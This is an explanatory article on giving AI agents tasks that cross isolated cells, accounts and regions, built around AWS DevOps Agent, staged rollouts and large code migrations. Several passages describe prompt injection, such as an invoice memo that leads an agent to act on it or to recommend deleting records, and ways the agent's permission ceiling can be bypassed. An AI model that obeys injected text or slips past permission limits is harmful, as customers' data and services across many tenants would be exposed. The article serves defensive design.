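# AI agent tasks that span many tenants, regions or accounts

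## Partitioned systems and the tasks that cross them

Companies that run large online services split them into separate parts, so that a bad update or a stolen password in one part harms only the customers served there. Some tasks involve more than one part, and these are *cross-cell tasks*. Moving a customer involves two parts, and an engineer tracking an attacker may have to look at all of them. Companies have started giving such tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to run commands and change settings with the credentials their operators give them. An agent that can act in every part at once can undo the protection the split provides.

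### Tenants, accounts, regions and cells

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Many companies use these to run software services for their own customers. Each of those customers is a *tenant*, meaning that its data and settings are kept in a system shared with other customers. Sharing saves money, but a mistake can expose one tenant's data to another, which AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* describes as a potentially unrecoverable event for the business responsible.

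An *account* is a cloud provider's unit of ownership and permission, with its own resources and access rules. AWS calls accounts the foundational security boundary of its cloud. A credential from one account gives no access to another until somebody grants it, so if a company keeps payroll and invoicing in separate accounts, an intruder can take over one without getting into the other.

A *region* is a geographic area in which a cloud provider runs its services separately from other areas. While planning its second region, in Ireland, AWS considered a seamless global network in which customers could read and change stored data from either region. It dropped the idea because errors could have spread between regions, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). AWS applies the same caution within a region, where it groups data centers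 into zones that share no power supply or core network. New engineers learn within about a week never to touch more than one zone at a time, and not to build tools that could.

Dividing a cloud into regions limits the spread of faults better than it limits where a credential works. AWS runs one permission system for all its ordinary commercial regions and separate ones for China and the US government, according to AWS's *Partitions*. A credential can therefore be valid in every commercial region at once, even though AWS keeps the regions' power supplies and databases separate.

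A single service can be divided in the same way, into *cells*. Each cell is a complete, independent copy of the system that serves only some of the customers. In the simplest example in AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), each cell has its own load balancer (which spreads incoming requests over several servers), servers and database. AWS compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Slack, the workplace messaging company, spent a year and a half moving its most critical user-facing services to this design.

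A company that sells invoicing software to 5,000 tenants might run it as 100 cells of 50 tenants each, with every cell in its own account. If one cell fails for an afternoon, 50 tenants (1%) lose access to their invoices and the other 4,950 are unaffected.

Dividing a system into cells does not by itself reduce the total amount of failure. Suppose each copy of the software breaks down for two hours a year. If one copy serves 5,000 tenants, they lose 10,000 tenant-hours in total. With 100 cells of 50 tenants each, there are 100 breakdowns that each cost 100 tenant-hours, so the total is the same. AWS generalizes this by saying that *n* cells fail *n* times as often, with 1/*n* of the impact each time. AWS then argues that real cells do better because they are small enough to test at full load and quicker to repair. But the basic benefit is that cells fail separately. Anything that makes them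 all fail together removes that benefit, while the operator still pays for 100 copies.

### Reach, blast radius and the control plane

An agent's *reach* is everything its credentials would let it read or change. The *blast radius* is how much a mistake or an attack harms before it is stopped. In the invoicing company, an agent that can change settings in all 100 cells has a reach of 5,000 tenants. If it installs a faulty setting cell by cell and an alarm halts it after the third, the blast radius is 150 tenants. Whoever issues the credentials sets the reach before the work begins. The blast radius depends on how soon the fault becomes visible and whether anyone is watching, and an attacker who takes over the agent has no reason to go slowly.

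Most cross-cell work runs through the *control plane*, the part of a system that creates, configures, moves and removes resources. The *data plane* is the part that serves customers. When the invoicing company outgrows its 100 cells, its control plane creates cell 101 and sends the new address to the router, the shared component that directs each request to the right cell. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classes creating a storage bucket as control-plane work and reading the files in it as data-plane work. An agent might have permission to delete a database but not to read its rows, or the reverse, so a phrase like "access to all cells" doesn't specify which kind of access is meant.

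A control plane can also stop working without interrupting service to customers, because existing cells keep following their last instructions. This doesn't protect customers when the control plane sends a wrong instruction to every cell.

Ideally, AWS says, cells do not call each other or share databases or storage, and they preferably run in separate accounts. A fault in a shared database can affect every cell that uses it. Similarly, if cell 12 can't work without cell 47, a fault in cell 47 stops the tenants in both cells, 100 in total. AWS accepts that some interactions between cells are "inevitable", but says they should make up a minority of the workload and go back through the router instead of directly from cell to cell.

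That minority is a share of the service's ordinary workload, so it is a poor guide to the risk in administrative tasks. Moving one tenant a week is a tiny fraction of a workload with millions of invoice requests, but the program that makes the move can delete everything the tenant owns.

### Four kinds of cross-cell task

Tasks that cross cells differ considerably in what they need. Most of the disagreement about agents makes more sense when those needs are considered separately.

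| Task | Must read | Must change | Order or timing | What one cell can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration of a tenant | The tenant's data in the old and new cells | Both cells and the routing entry | Strict order; a short pause in the tenant's writes | Export, import, local checks |
| Global incident response | Alerts and logs, possibly from every cell | Affected cells, sometimes all | Speed matters; some fixes may have to land together | Local diagnosis and containment |
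| Cross-customer analytics | Records or totals from every cell | Nothing that serves customers | Order rarely matters | Counting and summing |
| Infrastructure-wide change | Versions, settings and health of every cell | Every cell | Usually one group after another | Nearly all of the installation and testing |

Migration has the most awkward requirements. Suppose a tenant has grown too big for cell 12 and the company wants it in cell 47. AWS divides such a move into four phases:

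1. Clone the data into cell 47, as a copy that does not yet count.
2. Make the copy in cell 47 the authoritative one.
3. Redirect the tenant's requests from cell 12 to cell 47.
4. Forget the data in cell 12, that is, delete it.

Cloning reads from one cell and writes to the other. Cell 12 has to stop accepting new invoices before the second phase changes cell 47, or anything the tenant enters in between will be missing from the authoritative copy. Redirecting changes routing information outside both cells, and the last phase deletes data from cell 12. No credential for a single cell covers all these phases. The company could split the job between two programs, each with credentials for its own cell, but one would then delete the original because the other had reported that the copy was good, and a false report would do as much damage as a bad credential.

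GitLab, which hosts software projects for other companies, has published its plans for moves of this kind. In GitLab's *Cells*, the migration tool puts a customer into a maintenance mode that blocks writes until the copy is complete and verified and the routing table points to the new cell. The permitted interruption is up to 24 hours in an early version and ideally zero later. A newer design, GitLab's *Cells* (2024), runs each migration on the destination cell to avoid making a central machine a single point of failure, and includes a requirement for a way to move a customer back. GitLab's *Organization Data Migration Feature Parity Phase 1* adds a comparison of checksums (short fingerprints of the data) between the two cells before the switch, which again means reading both. These are still mostly plans. In late February 2026, the project had yet to complete a successful test move in GitLab's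 staging environment.

A single move needs authority over one tenant's data in two cells. Even if the company can only grant permissions for whole cells, a move exposes about 100 of the 5,000 tenants, or 2%. But the next move may involve a different pair of cells, so an agent with standing permission to make any move can reach all 5,000 tenants, although it never needs more than two cells at a time.

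Incident response involves both reading and changing systems, and products already treat the two differently. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported on an AI agent for GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, which was then in preview. The agent can analyze one security finding, one account, or up to 100 accounts in the same organization. The invoicing company would just fit within that limit if it used one account per cell. AWS's incident response service leaves containment, such as cutting off a compromised machine, switched off until the customer grants the necessary roles, which the customer can create account by account or across the whole organization.

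Such an agent may not need to read every cell's raw data. In one AWS design, each cell has its own monitoring and the central dashboard holds only aggregates, such as how many cells have errors. GitLab planned to send alerts from all cells to one global alert manager, each with a cell identifier and links back to that cell's monitoring. An agent could learn which cells are in trouble from GitLab's alerts, or at least how many from the AWS dashboard, without opening customer data. It might then need raw logs, but perhaps only from the affected cells. The hard case for changes is a stolen credential that works in every cell, because revoking it one cell at a time leaves the thief with access to the others.

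Analytics requires the widest read access but no changes to anything customers use. GitLab's analysts use data that a pipeline copies out of the company's databases. Under an early plan for that pipeline, also part of GitLab's *Cells*, it would capture every insertion, update and deletion from all cells, and would have direct or indirect access to the databases so that it could catch up after a failure. This copying carries risk because it puts a second copy of many customers' records in one place, outside the cells.

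Some questions can be answered without that copy. To find the average number of invoices per tenant, each of the 100 cells can report its total invoices and its number of tenants, and a central program can add up both and divide. The median is harder because it can't be calculated from the cells' separate medians; each cell would have to send at least a rough distribution. A search for one fraudster who has signed up as a tenant in several cells requires matching individual records across them. So "analytics" tasks range from those that need hardly any access to individual data to those that need a lot.

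An infrastructure-wide change, such as a new software version or security setting, is the reverse case, because it involves little reading but has to be applied everywhere. This is true even when tenants are fully separated. AWS's *Re-defining multi-tenancy* considers a service in which each tenant has a dedicated copy and shares no resources, and the provider still manages the tenants together and gives all of them each new version. Installing a change in one cell rarely depends on installing it in another, so nearly all of the work can happen inside single cells. AWS advises deploying in waves of one or more cells and rolling back at any sign of failure. The decision after each wave about whether to continue to the next has to be made across cells.

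### What an AI agent adds

Scripts and human operators did all four kinds of task before AI agents existed, and their mistakes could cross cells too. Agents add another risk because they decide what to do partly from text they read during the task, and they may wrongly follow some of that text as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a tenant in cell 12 could type a sentence into the memo line of an invoice. An ordinary database would only store it, but an agent investigating a billing fault might obey it.

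Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the problem to the models, which do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. It suggests treating such a model as a "confusable deputy", a system with legitimate authority that an outsider can trick into using that authority for the outsider's benefit. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants misled all 13 frontier models, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Newer models resist human attackers much better, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that even the most robust ones remain vulnerable to stronger automated attacks.

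If an agent is confined to cell 12, a successful injection there puts at most 50 tenants at risk. An agent that reads in cell 12 and can write in the other 99 connects cells that the company's engineers took care to keep separate.

Companies are still using agents across accounts. AWS (2025) announced that the agent in its Transform service could move servers from a company's own data centers into several AWS accounts, in waves. The service keeps some boundaries between regions and accounts. Each job has one target region, so AWS tells customers moving servers to two regions to create separate jobs. According to AWS's instructions, an administrator of the target account must also approve the connection before the agent can use it. This is a migration into the cloud rather than between cells, but AWS also had to decide how far one agent's authority should extend.

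### Four positions

One answer is to let the agent read in every cell but change nothing, leaving people or existing tools to act on what it finds. Another is to let it make changes in one cell at a time, with credentials for only that cell. A third uses a *coordinator*, an agent or program that plans the whole task and directs an *executor* inside each cell. Each executor holds its cell's credentials, and the coordinator holds as few privileges as possible. Opponents of this arrangement would do without a coordinator, because anyone who can mislead it can steer all 100 executors, which puts all 5,000 tenants at risk again.

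## The case for reading everywhere and changing nothing

The case for letting an agent read in every tenant, region and account but change nothing rests on two claims. The first is that incidents often start in a different account from the one where customers notice them, so an agent confined to one account will miss many causes. The second is that an agent without write access can't break anything, even if its conclusions are wrong.

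*Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments*, a guide by an AWS account manager on AWS re:Post, traces a slow response in one account to a database in a second account, which has run out of connections because of a software update launched from a third. An agent with credentials for only the first account would see only the slow responses.

Second, AWS argues that the most dangerous part of an incident is applying a fix under pressure, not investigating. It therefore designed its agent to write a repair plan and leave a person to carry it out. At the invoicing company, such an agent could read about all 5,000 tenants but change none of them. A wrong diagnosis might still lead to a bad fix, but an engineer would have a chance to catch it first.

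### How AWS kept its agent read-only

AWS built its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, on the principle of reading everywhere and changing nothing. AWS (2026) announced on March 31 that the agent was generally available. In August 2026 it added some write actions, which are off unless customers switch them on. AWS introduced the agent's successor, AWS Ops Agent, at a conference late in the year, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

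The agent works inside an *Agent Space*, which AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* defines as a logical container for the accounts and outside tools the agent can use and the people who can use the agent. A company creates the space in one account, the *primary account*, and connects others to it as *secondary accounts*. The agent does not discover secondary accounts on its own, according to AWS re:Post's *How DevOps Agent handle incident resolution across multiple AWS accounts*, so someone has to set up access in each one.

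The agent gets that access through a *role*, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. In AWS's original instructions, an administrator of the secondary account creates the role and attaches a read-only permissions policy, which determines what the agent can do there. A separate trust policy determines who can use the role. At first it named the agent's role in the primary account, so whoever controlled that role could also access the secondary accounts. Since July 8, 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, the trust policy has named AWS's agent service directly and tied it to one primary account and one Agent Space. This prevents another team from using the role through the same service from its own space.

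AWS adds a *permission ceiling*, which is the most the role could ever do for the agent, whatever an administrator attaches to it:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ permission ceiling

The symbol ∩ means an action must appear in both. If the administrator of cell 12 accidentally attaches full administrator rights to the role, the agent still can't delete anything there.

Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, tried something very close to this, giving the role full administrator rights and asking the agent to count the events in an activity log. The query scanned about 6.25 GB of data and then failed because the agent wasn't allowed to save the result to storage. The ceiling stopped a write that the role's own permissions would have allowed, though one case doesn't prove that it stops every write. The test also exposed a drawback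 of the design, since some jobs that only read data still need somewhere to save the result.

The meaning of "read-only" has widened. The guide on AWS re:Post describes a limit that lets the agent read settings and other metadata but not the messages in a queue or the rows in a database. Takayama found that by the end of July customers could opt in to database reads. Since August 5 they have been able to enable any action in AWS's general read-only policy. The agent can now read the invoices themselves if the invoicing company's administrators allow it.

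To decide where to look, the agent builds a map of the company's resources and how they depend on each other. AWS's *What is a DevOps Agent Topology?* lists the inputs, which include deployment templates, resource tags and observed traffic between services. The agent may also investigate resources that aren't on the map. AWS warns customers not to mistake the map for a list of permissions, because only the access policies limit what the agent can reach.

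### An investigation across three accounts

An example in the AWS re:Post guide shows why the map has to cross accounts. A service in business unit A can't connect to a database in business unit B. Each unit has its own production account, and traffic between them passes through a shared network account.

1. The agent starts in A's account and checks the firewall rules around the service. They allow outgoing connections, so the fault isn't there.
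2. It moves to the shared network account and reads the table that directs traffic between accounts. The route to B's network is missing, and a named user removed it 15 minutes earlier.
3. It reports the cause as an unintended deletion during an infrastructure change.

In a similar example from the same guide, the agent also reads a central log account to confirm what changed and when. That account holds a record of administrative actions in every account.

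An agent confined to A's account would have found correct firewall rules and a connection that failed anyway. One confined to B's would have seen a healthy database receiving no requests from A. One confined to the network account might have taken the deleted route for a deliberate change. Diagnosing the problem requires combining the symptom in A's or B's account with the route deletion in the network account.

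Wide access also helps an agent reject wrong explanations. AWS describes an online store whose checkout slows down at peak hours. The agent considers three causes: a settings change 20 minutes before the trouble began, a slow payment provider, and a database near its limit of connections. The settings change affected only how much detail the logs contain. The payment provider is slow, but it slowed down after the checkout did, so its slowness is a symptom. That leaves the database, which has been at 94% of its limit since the trouble started. An agent that couldn't read the payment provider's timings might well have blamed the provider.

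AWS wrote both examples as illustrations. The measured results come from customers quoted on AWS's product page. Western Governors University says the agent helped it resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, and Zenchef, a restaurant software company, reports that an investigation took 20–30 minutes instead of one or two hours. These are good results for AI diagnosis but weak evidence for reading across accounts. The university's fault was in the configuration of a single function, and Zenchef's was a bug in a new software version. An agent confined to the right account might have found either fault.

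Several confined agents could also share their findings. AWS now offers a version of this called constellations, in which a lead Agent Space coordinates an investigation across other teams' spaces. According to AWS, each team keeps its own access boundaries. In the deleted-route case, A's agent could report the failed connection and the network team's agent could reply that the route had been deleted, without either reading the other's account. An engineer at Capital One says constellations help the bank find causes faster, but gives no figures. If that holds up, the existence of cross-account causes is a stronger reason to share findings across every cell than to give one agent credentials for all of them.

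### Choosing how much one agent can read

Even AWS suggests matching each space to an on-call team (the engineers who respond when a particular application fails) rather than using one space for a whole company. It warns that an agent can miss the cause of a failure if its space is too narrow, and that it slows down if the space is too broad because it has more combinations of resources to consider. A store with three production accounts and two for staging and development would have one space for production and another for everything else.

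The AWS re:Post guide also recommends one space per service, or 5 to 15 spaces for a company with 50 to 100 accounts. One reason it gives is accuracy, since the agent can draw on every account in its space during any investigation, and a smaller map keeps its reasoning more focused. The guide reports that stress tests with hundreds of secondary accounts in a space caused no performance problems. The case for smaller spaces therefore seems to rest more on accuracy than on speed, and neither guide supports it with a measurement.

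This advice works less well for companies that divide their accounts into cells than for those that divide them by service. The invoicing company has one service in 100 accounts, so one space per service would give a single agent read access to all 5,000 tenants. The company could instead create ten spaces of ten cells, limiting each space to 500 tenants, but it would have to choose that division itself.

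The guide also recommends a platform space for the central engineering team. In this space, the agent can read the shared network account, the central logs, the security tools and every production account, because a network fault can affect any of them. The guide adds the central log account to each service space as well, so that the agent can trace actions in accounts it cannot access directly. A space for ten invoicing cells would then include a record of administrative activity in the other 90.

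According to the guide, sharing the network and log accounts among spaces is "NOT a security concern" because the agent's role is read-only. That is a fair argument about changes, since the agent can't delete another route, but it doesn't address leaks. The guide also tells companies whose business units operate independently to keep each unit's agent out of the others' accounts, partly to keep their data separate, and that advice would have little point if read access were harmless.

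### Exempting the agent from region restrictions

Many companies have an organization-wide rule that blocks activity outside a few approved regions. The rule also stops the agent from investigating anything outside those regions. The AWS re:Post guide suggests exempting the agent's role.

Its sample rule denies every action outside two regions, in Virginia and Ireland, unless the role's name begins with "DevOpsAgentRole-". This exemption is broader than a read-only agent needs, because it allows all actions, including writes, to bypass the restriction and applies to any role with a matching name in any account the rule covers. AWS still limits the agent's own sessions to read-only actions. But anyone who can create roles could give another program a role with the same prefix, and that program could then use any write permissions it had in regions the company meant to close.

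A company could instead exempt only read actions, list the exact roles that get the exemption, and restrict who can create or alter those roles. It should also check whether it needs the exemption. If the rule has been in force since an account was opened, the blocked regions may contain little to investigate.

Region rules don't control where the language model runs, either. AWS says it processes requests from the European Union within the EU, but may process requests from Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo anywhere in the world, regardless of the customer's region policies.

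### From diagnosis to repair

Once the agent has found a cause, it writes a mitigation plan. According to AWS, the plan includes the strategy, the individual steps, checks to run before changing anything, success criteria, and a way to reverse the change. In the original design, the agent could write only to tickets and support cases. It sends its findings to engineers through tools such as Slack or ServiceNow, and somebody with write access carries out the plan. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes the same pattern for network firewalls, where the agent reads logs, routes and recent changes, then presents a plan for review.

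The claim that a read-only agent can't break anything is weakest at this hand-off. An instruction hidden in an invoice memo couldn't make the agent delete billing records, but it might lead the agent to recommend deleting them as part of a repair. An engineer who approved the plan without checking it would then supply the missing permission. AWS's agent keeps a journal of its reasoning and actions that it can't edit afterward. Reviewers can check the plan against this journal, but someone still has to read it, possibly in the middle of the night.

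The plan may also go to another agent. AWS has published a way to pass it to Kiro, its AI coding tool, which runs without an interactive user and is meant to complete the repair. The investigating agent remains read-only, but the system as a whole can make changes. Unless the plan is checked by a person or an independent process before Kiro acts on it, a mistaken plan can lead to a mistaken change almost as easily as if one agent had done both jobs.

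Custom tools create a similar gap. The AWS re:Post guide explains how a company can get around the permission ceiling by connecting its own tool server, which runs under a separate role that the ceiling doesn't cover. If that server has tools that write, the agent could use them to make changes. AWS advises customers to connect only tools that read, because of prompt injection. Whether an agent is read-only therefore depends on everything connected to it as well as its own role.

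Analytics is the only one of the four kinds of cross-cell task that an agent can finish with read-only access. Even then, the agent may need one place to save its results, as Takayama's failed query showed. In incident response, the agent can complete the diagnosis but cannot cut off an attacker or restore a deleted route.

A read-only agent can do much of the preparation for infrastructure-wide changes. For version upgrades, AWS has the agent find the affected resources, compare upgrade paths and write a specification of the change, which Kiro then applies. A read-only agent could also watch the health of each rollout wave and recommend whether to continue. Installing the new version in 100 cells still requires write access to all of them, and the company has to decide who or what should hold that access.

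A read-only agent helps least with migration. It can list what a tenant owns in cell 12 and compare checksums once the copy in cell 47 exists, but it can't carry out any phase of the move because every phase changes something.

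## The case for working one cell at a time

The agent that installs a new software version on all 100 of the invoicing company's cells doesn't need write access to all of them at once. It can update one cell, lose its access, and move to the next only after the first has stayed healthy for a while. This limits the agent's reach to 50 tenants at a time instead of 5,000, and gives the company a chance to catch a faulty change after a few cells. However, a change that could take minutes takes days this way.

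### The procedure in one cell

Suppose the agent has to install the new version in cell 12.

1. A credential service confirms that the cell is healthy and issues a *session credential*, which works only in cell 12 and expires after an hour.
2. The agent installs the new version and runs the cell's tests.
3. The service revokes the credential.
4. A monitoring program watches the cell's error rate and response times for the *bake time*, say one day.
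5. If the cell stays healthy, the service issues a credential for the next cell. If it doesn't, the run stops and cell 12 goes back to the old version.

The third step comes before the wait because an agent misled by an invoice memo would otherwise have a day to act on it. A separate program should do the monitoring, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge the result. Rolling back requires write access again. Giving that access to an ordinary program that can only restore the previous version seems better than giving a new credential to the agent whose change has just failed.

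Enforcing the sequence through the credential matters because an instruction to go slowly doesn't reduce the agent's reach. The credential service can still issue access to any cell. If it is a simple program that works through a fixed list and never reads customers' text, prompt injection can't make it issue the wrong access, though a bug or an intruder still could.

AWS supports some of this in CloudFormation, its tool for creating cloud resources from a template. An operator can choose how many accounts to change at a time, the order of the regions, and whether to change them in sequence or in parallel. For a company with 100 accounts, the default in AWS's *StackSetOperationPreferences* works out to one account at a time. The operator also sets a failure tolerance, which is the share of accounts in a region where the operation can fail before CloudFormation stops it there. This setting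 counts failed operations, so a version that installs cleanly but starts miscalculating invoices an hour later might not trigger it. The operator has to catch faults like that during the bake time, and AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists rapid follow-on deployments without bake time as a common mistake.

### Growing waves

If the company waited a day after every cell, the last cell would get the new version more than three months after the first. Operators therefore change cells in *waves*, starting with very few and adding more as their confidence grows.

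The benefit can be calculated under some simplifying assumptions. Let *p* be the probability that a cell with a faulty change visibly goes wrong during its bake time. If the cells reveal the fault independently of each other, a wave of *w* cells passes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*w*. The first wave always suffers the fault. The second suffers it only if the first raised no alarm, the third only if neither of the first two did, and so on. For four waves:

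expected cells harmed = w₁ + w₂(1 − p)^(w₁) + w₃(1 − p)^(w₁ + w₂) + w₄(1 − p)^(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

With waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 cells and *p* = 0.5, the average number of cells harmed is 1 + 2 + 0.47 + 0.0001, or about 3.5, compared with all 100 if the change were made everywhere at once. Half the time the company stops after one cell, and in another 47% of cases it stops after five. In about 3% of cases the fault reaches 20 cells, and the chance that it reaches the last 80 is roughly one in a million.

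These results depend heavily on *p*:

| Chance that a faulty cell shows the fault | Cells harmed, waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 | Cells harmed, strictly one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 45.1 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 84.7 | 63.4 |

With a one-day bake time, the four waves delay the last cells by three days, and the company watches those cells for a fourth day. Every change is delayed this way, although the delay helps only when the change is faulty. Going one cell at a time would delay the last cell by 99 days. For obvious faults, that extra delay saves only one or two cells. It saves more when faults are hard to see, but a longer bake time or better monitoring might raise *p* and save those cells with less delay.

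The calculation assumes that every cell gets the same change, that *p* is the same everywhere, that the alarm stops the next wave, and that rolling back repairs the harm. It also assumes that the cells are independent. This last assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because a latent fault triggered by a certain date stays hidden in all the early cells at once.

A cell also needs enough traffic to reveal a fault. A fault that breaks one request in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 requests, and more than a 99% chance in 5,000. A quiet cell of 50 small tenants can look healthy for a day because hardly anyone has used the broken feature.

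### Staged changes at Amazon and Cloudflare

Amazon's method predates AI agents. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, described it in a June 2020 article that AWS (2021) later sent to the US standards agency NIST. A colleague must approve every change. A program called a *pipeline* then takes the change through fixed stages of testing and installation, usually with nobody watching.

The first wave in Liguori's example goes to a region with few requests, to limit the harm, and the second goes to a busy one, where customers are likely to use all the new code. The third wave covers three regions, the fourth up to 12, and the fifth covers the rest of the 24 regions AWS had at the time. Within each region, the pipeline still changes only one zone or cell at a time. It starts with a single machine, or something similarly small, that handles at most 10% of the requests there.

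A typical pipeline waits at least an hour after that first machine, 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later one. It may also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain type, before it ends the wait. A change takes about four or five business days to reach every region.

If error rates or delays cross a threshold at any point, the pipeline restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call starts working on the problem. It won't start a new installation while an alarm is active. Many teams also block deployments on Fridays and late in the afternoon, because a fault that is slow to appear would then surface when fewer people are around.

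Liguori's article is about pacing, which limits the blast radius. In the accompanying submission, AWS recommends limiting reach through separate partitions for important workloads, least-privilege automated pipelines, and continuous removal of unused permissions. An operator that adopts the waves but gives an agent one credential for every region follows only the advice on pacing.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, already released software gradually, but some configuration changes still reached its whole network at once. Two of them set off global outages in November and December 2025. In May 2026 Cloudflare described its remedy, a system called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it in stages, monitors health and rolls it back automatically. Teams can put any kind of setting into a package, from a data file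 to a single on/off switch.

Feature switches are easy to overlook. AWS recommends them for risky features because an operator can turn a feature off without reinstalling the old version. But a switch that takes effect everywhere at once bypasses the staged rollout. Cloudflare's December outage involved such a switch in its global configuration system.

Cloudflare has also begun to split services by customer group. Its system for running customers' programs has a separate segment for free customers, which gets new versions first. The deployment process for this system ran more than 50 times in one week, so staged releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is based on the design, and it is plausible because the file that caused the outage was unreadable and would presumably fail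 in the first place it reached.

Each team chooses the measurements it uses to decide whether to continue, pause or revert. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a service that should return a server error for fewer than 0.1% of requests, measured over ten minutes. Cloudflare tests such rules by replaying data from past incidents to see how long the rules would have taken to trigger. The invoicing company could do the same to roughly estimate *p*. If its rules would have needed 30 hours to detect a typical past fault, a one-day bake time is too short.

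### AI-run migrations, one unit at a time

Several companies have published results from AI agents that modernize thousands of code *repositories*, each holding the source code for one or more pieces of software. The method is similar to working one cell at a time. The agent gets one repository at a time and proposes an edit, called a *pull request*, which changes the code only after a person or a program merges it. A repository differs from a cell because its code may serve every customer, and a merged edit still has to go through a rollout.

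The most detailed results come from Bloomberg, the financial data company. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on two campaigns aimed at about 8,600 repositories. One replaced an old system for building C++ programs, and the other changed how Python programs are packaged. Each migration ran in its own container, an isolated computing environment. The Python agent also had no network access and could not leave the repository's directory, so anything that misled it in one repository could not directly affect another.

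For each repository, ordinary programs chose the instructions, collected the background data and checked the result. The language model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, made the edit or extracted the information. If a check failed, the model received the errors and could try again up to three times.

| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before owners saw the edit | Full build and the project's own tests | Packaging rules and a simple start-up test |
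| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision after at least two months | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The code's owners were the bottleneck because they had to review, test and install every edit, for migrations that were useful but never urgent. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the campaigns to the checks. A C++ edit arrived already built and tested, whereas a wrong choice in a Python edit might surface only when the owner ran the program in production. That seems right, although the C++ repositories were also more alike and had an engineer assigned part-time to help with reviews.

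The team estimates that the 729 merged edits alone saved well over a thousand person-days. Some rejected edits were useful too. Owners rejected a Python edit in 51 repositories, but in 34 of them they later did the migration themselves, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the agent's work.

Spotify already had a system called Fleet Management that ran scripts across its repositories. It replaced the editing script with an AI agent, nicknamed Honk. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that the existing system still chose the repositories, opened the pull requests and handled reviews and merging. By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's edits, saving 60–90% of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the rate was 1,000 merged edits every ten days.

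Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) adds that a recent Java migration across its backend services took three days. It also reports 2.5 million automated maintenance edits, most of them merged without a person involved. That total covers several years and includes simple scripted updates, so it doesn't measure how far Spotify trusts the agent alone.

Google's move to Arm processors is the closest match to the sequential procedure because it extends to running services. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 38,156 code changes that let Google's software run on Arm as well as the older x86 processors. By then, Google had converted about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 software packages. A tool called Rosie split huge edits into small ones by code owner, ran the tests, requested reviews and submitted each piece once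 it passed.

Another program, CHAMP, then moved running services onto Arm machines "task by task, job by job, and cell by cell". (A cell at Google is a group of machines managed together, not a copy of a service for certain customers.) If a service crashed more often on Arm or returned more errors, CHAMP took it off those machines, reported a bug to its owners and tried again 30 days later. In one large group of applications, Google rolled back 1.8% in early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase. About 5% of owners refused the change at first and 0.6% later, and by the end Google approved the changes centrally.

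Conventional automation did most of this work. The AI agent in the study, CogniPort, repairs programs that fail to build or pass their tests on Arm. Christopher and colleagues tested it by undoing 245 past fixes, and it repaired 30% of the resulting failures. It ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, summarizes an earlier group of 39 Google migrations in which models did more of the work. Three developers made 595 changes in a year, and the model wrote about three quarters of them. The work took roughly half as long as before.

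These projects are good evidence that agents can do large jobs in small, separately checked pieces, but weaker evidence that doing the pieces in sequence protects customers. Google's rollback rates come closest to showing this, but none of the studies compares a staged migration with an instant one or counts the customers harmed by faulty edits.

### A fixed plan or the agent's own notes

An agent working through 100 cells will learn things on the way. For example, installation in cell 3 might fail until the agent clears an old cache. Rediscovering this in each of the remaining 97 cells would be wasteful, but anything the agent carries forward also connects cells that the credentials keep apart.

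Spotify used a fixed plan to move about 1,800 data pipelines off two old datasets. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how engineers wrote one file of instructions for the agent and gave it access to little else, to limit the range of possible outcomes. Their first version, adapted from a guide for people, left gaps, and the agent often guessed wrongly which new data field replaced an old one. The agent performed solidly across most repositories once the engineers spelled out every replacement in tables. Where a choice required judgment, they told the agent to leave the field alone and add a comment for the owners.

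Even with a fixed plan, the engineers gave up on one of the three types of pipeline because teams had written theirs too differently for a single set of instructions to cover. Most repositories of the other two types had no automatic tests, so owners had to test the edits by hand. Spotify rolled out 240 pull requests and estimates that this saved ten weeks of engineering work.

AWS takes the other approach in Transform custom, its agent for updating code. AWS says each run captures fixes and unusual cases that make later runs faster and more reliable. Its instructions differ on whether these lessons need approval before the agent reuses them. In one version, a lesson starts as "not approved" and an owner has to accept it first. Elsewhere, AWS says the agent extracts lessons from every run by default, and AWS advises customers to review them and archive any that aren't useful. Approval beforehand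 is safer, since a bad lesson can otherwise spread to many repositories before anyone reviews it.

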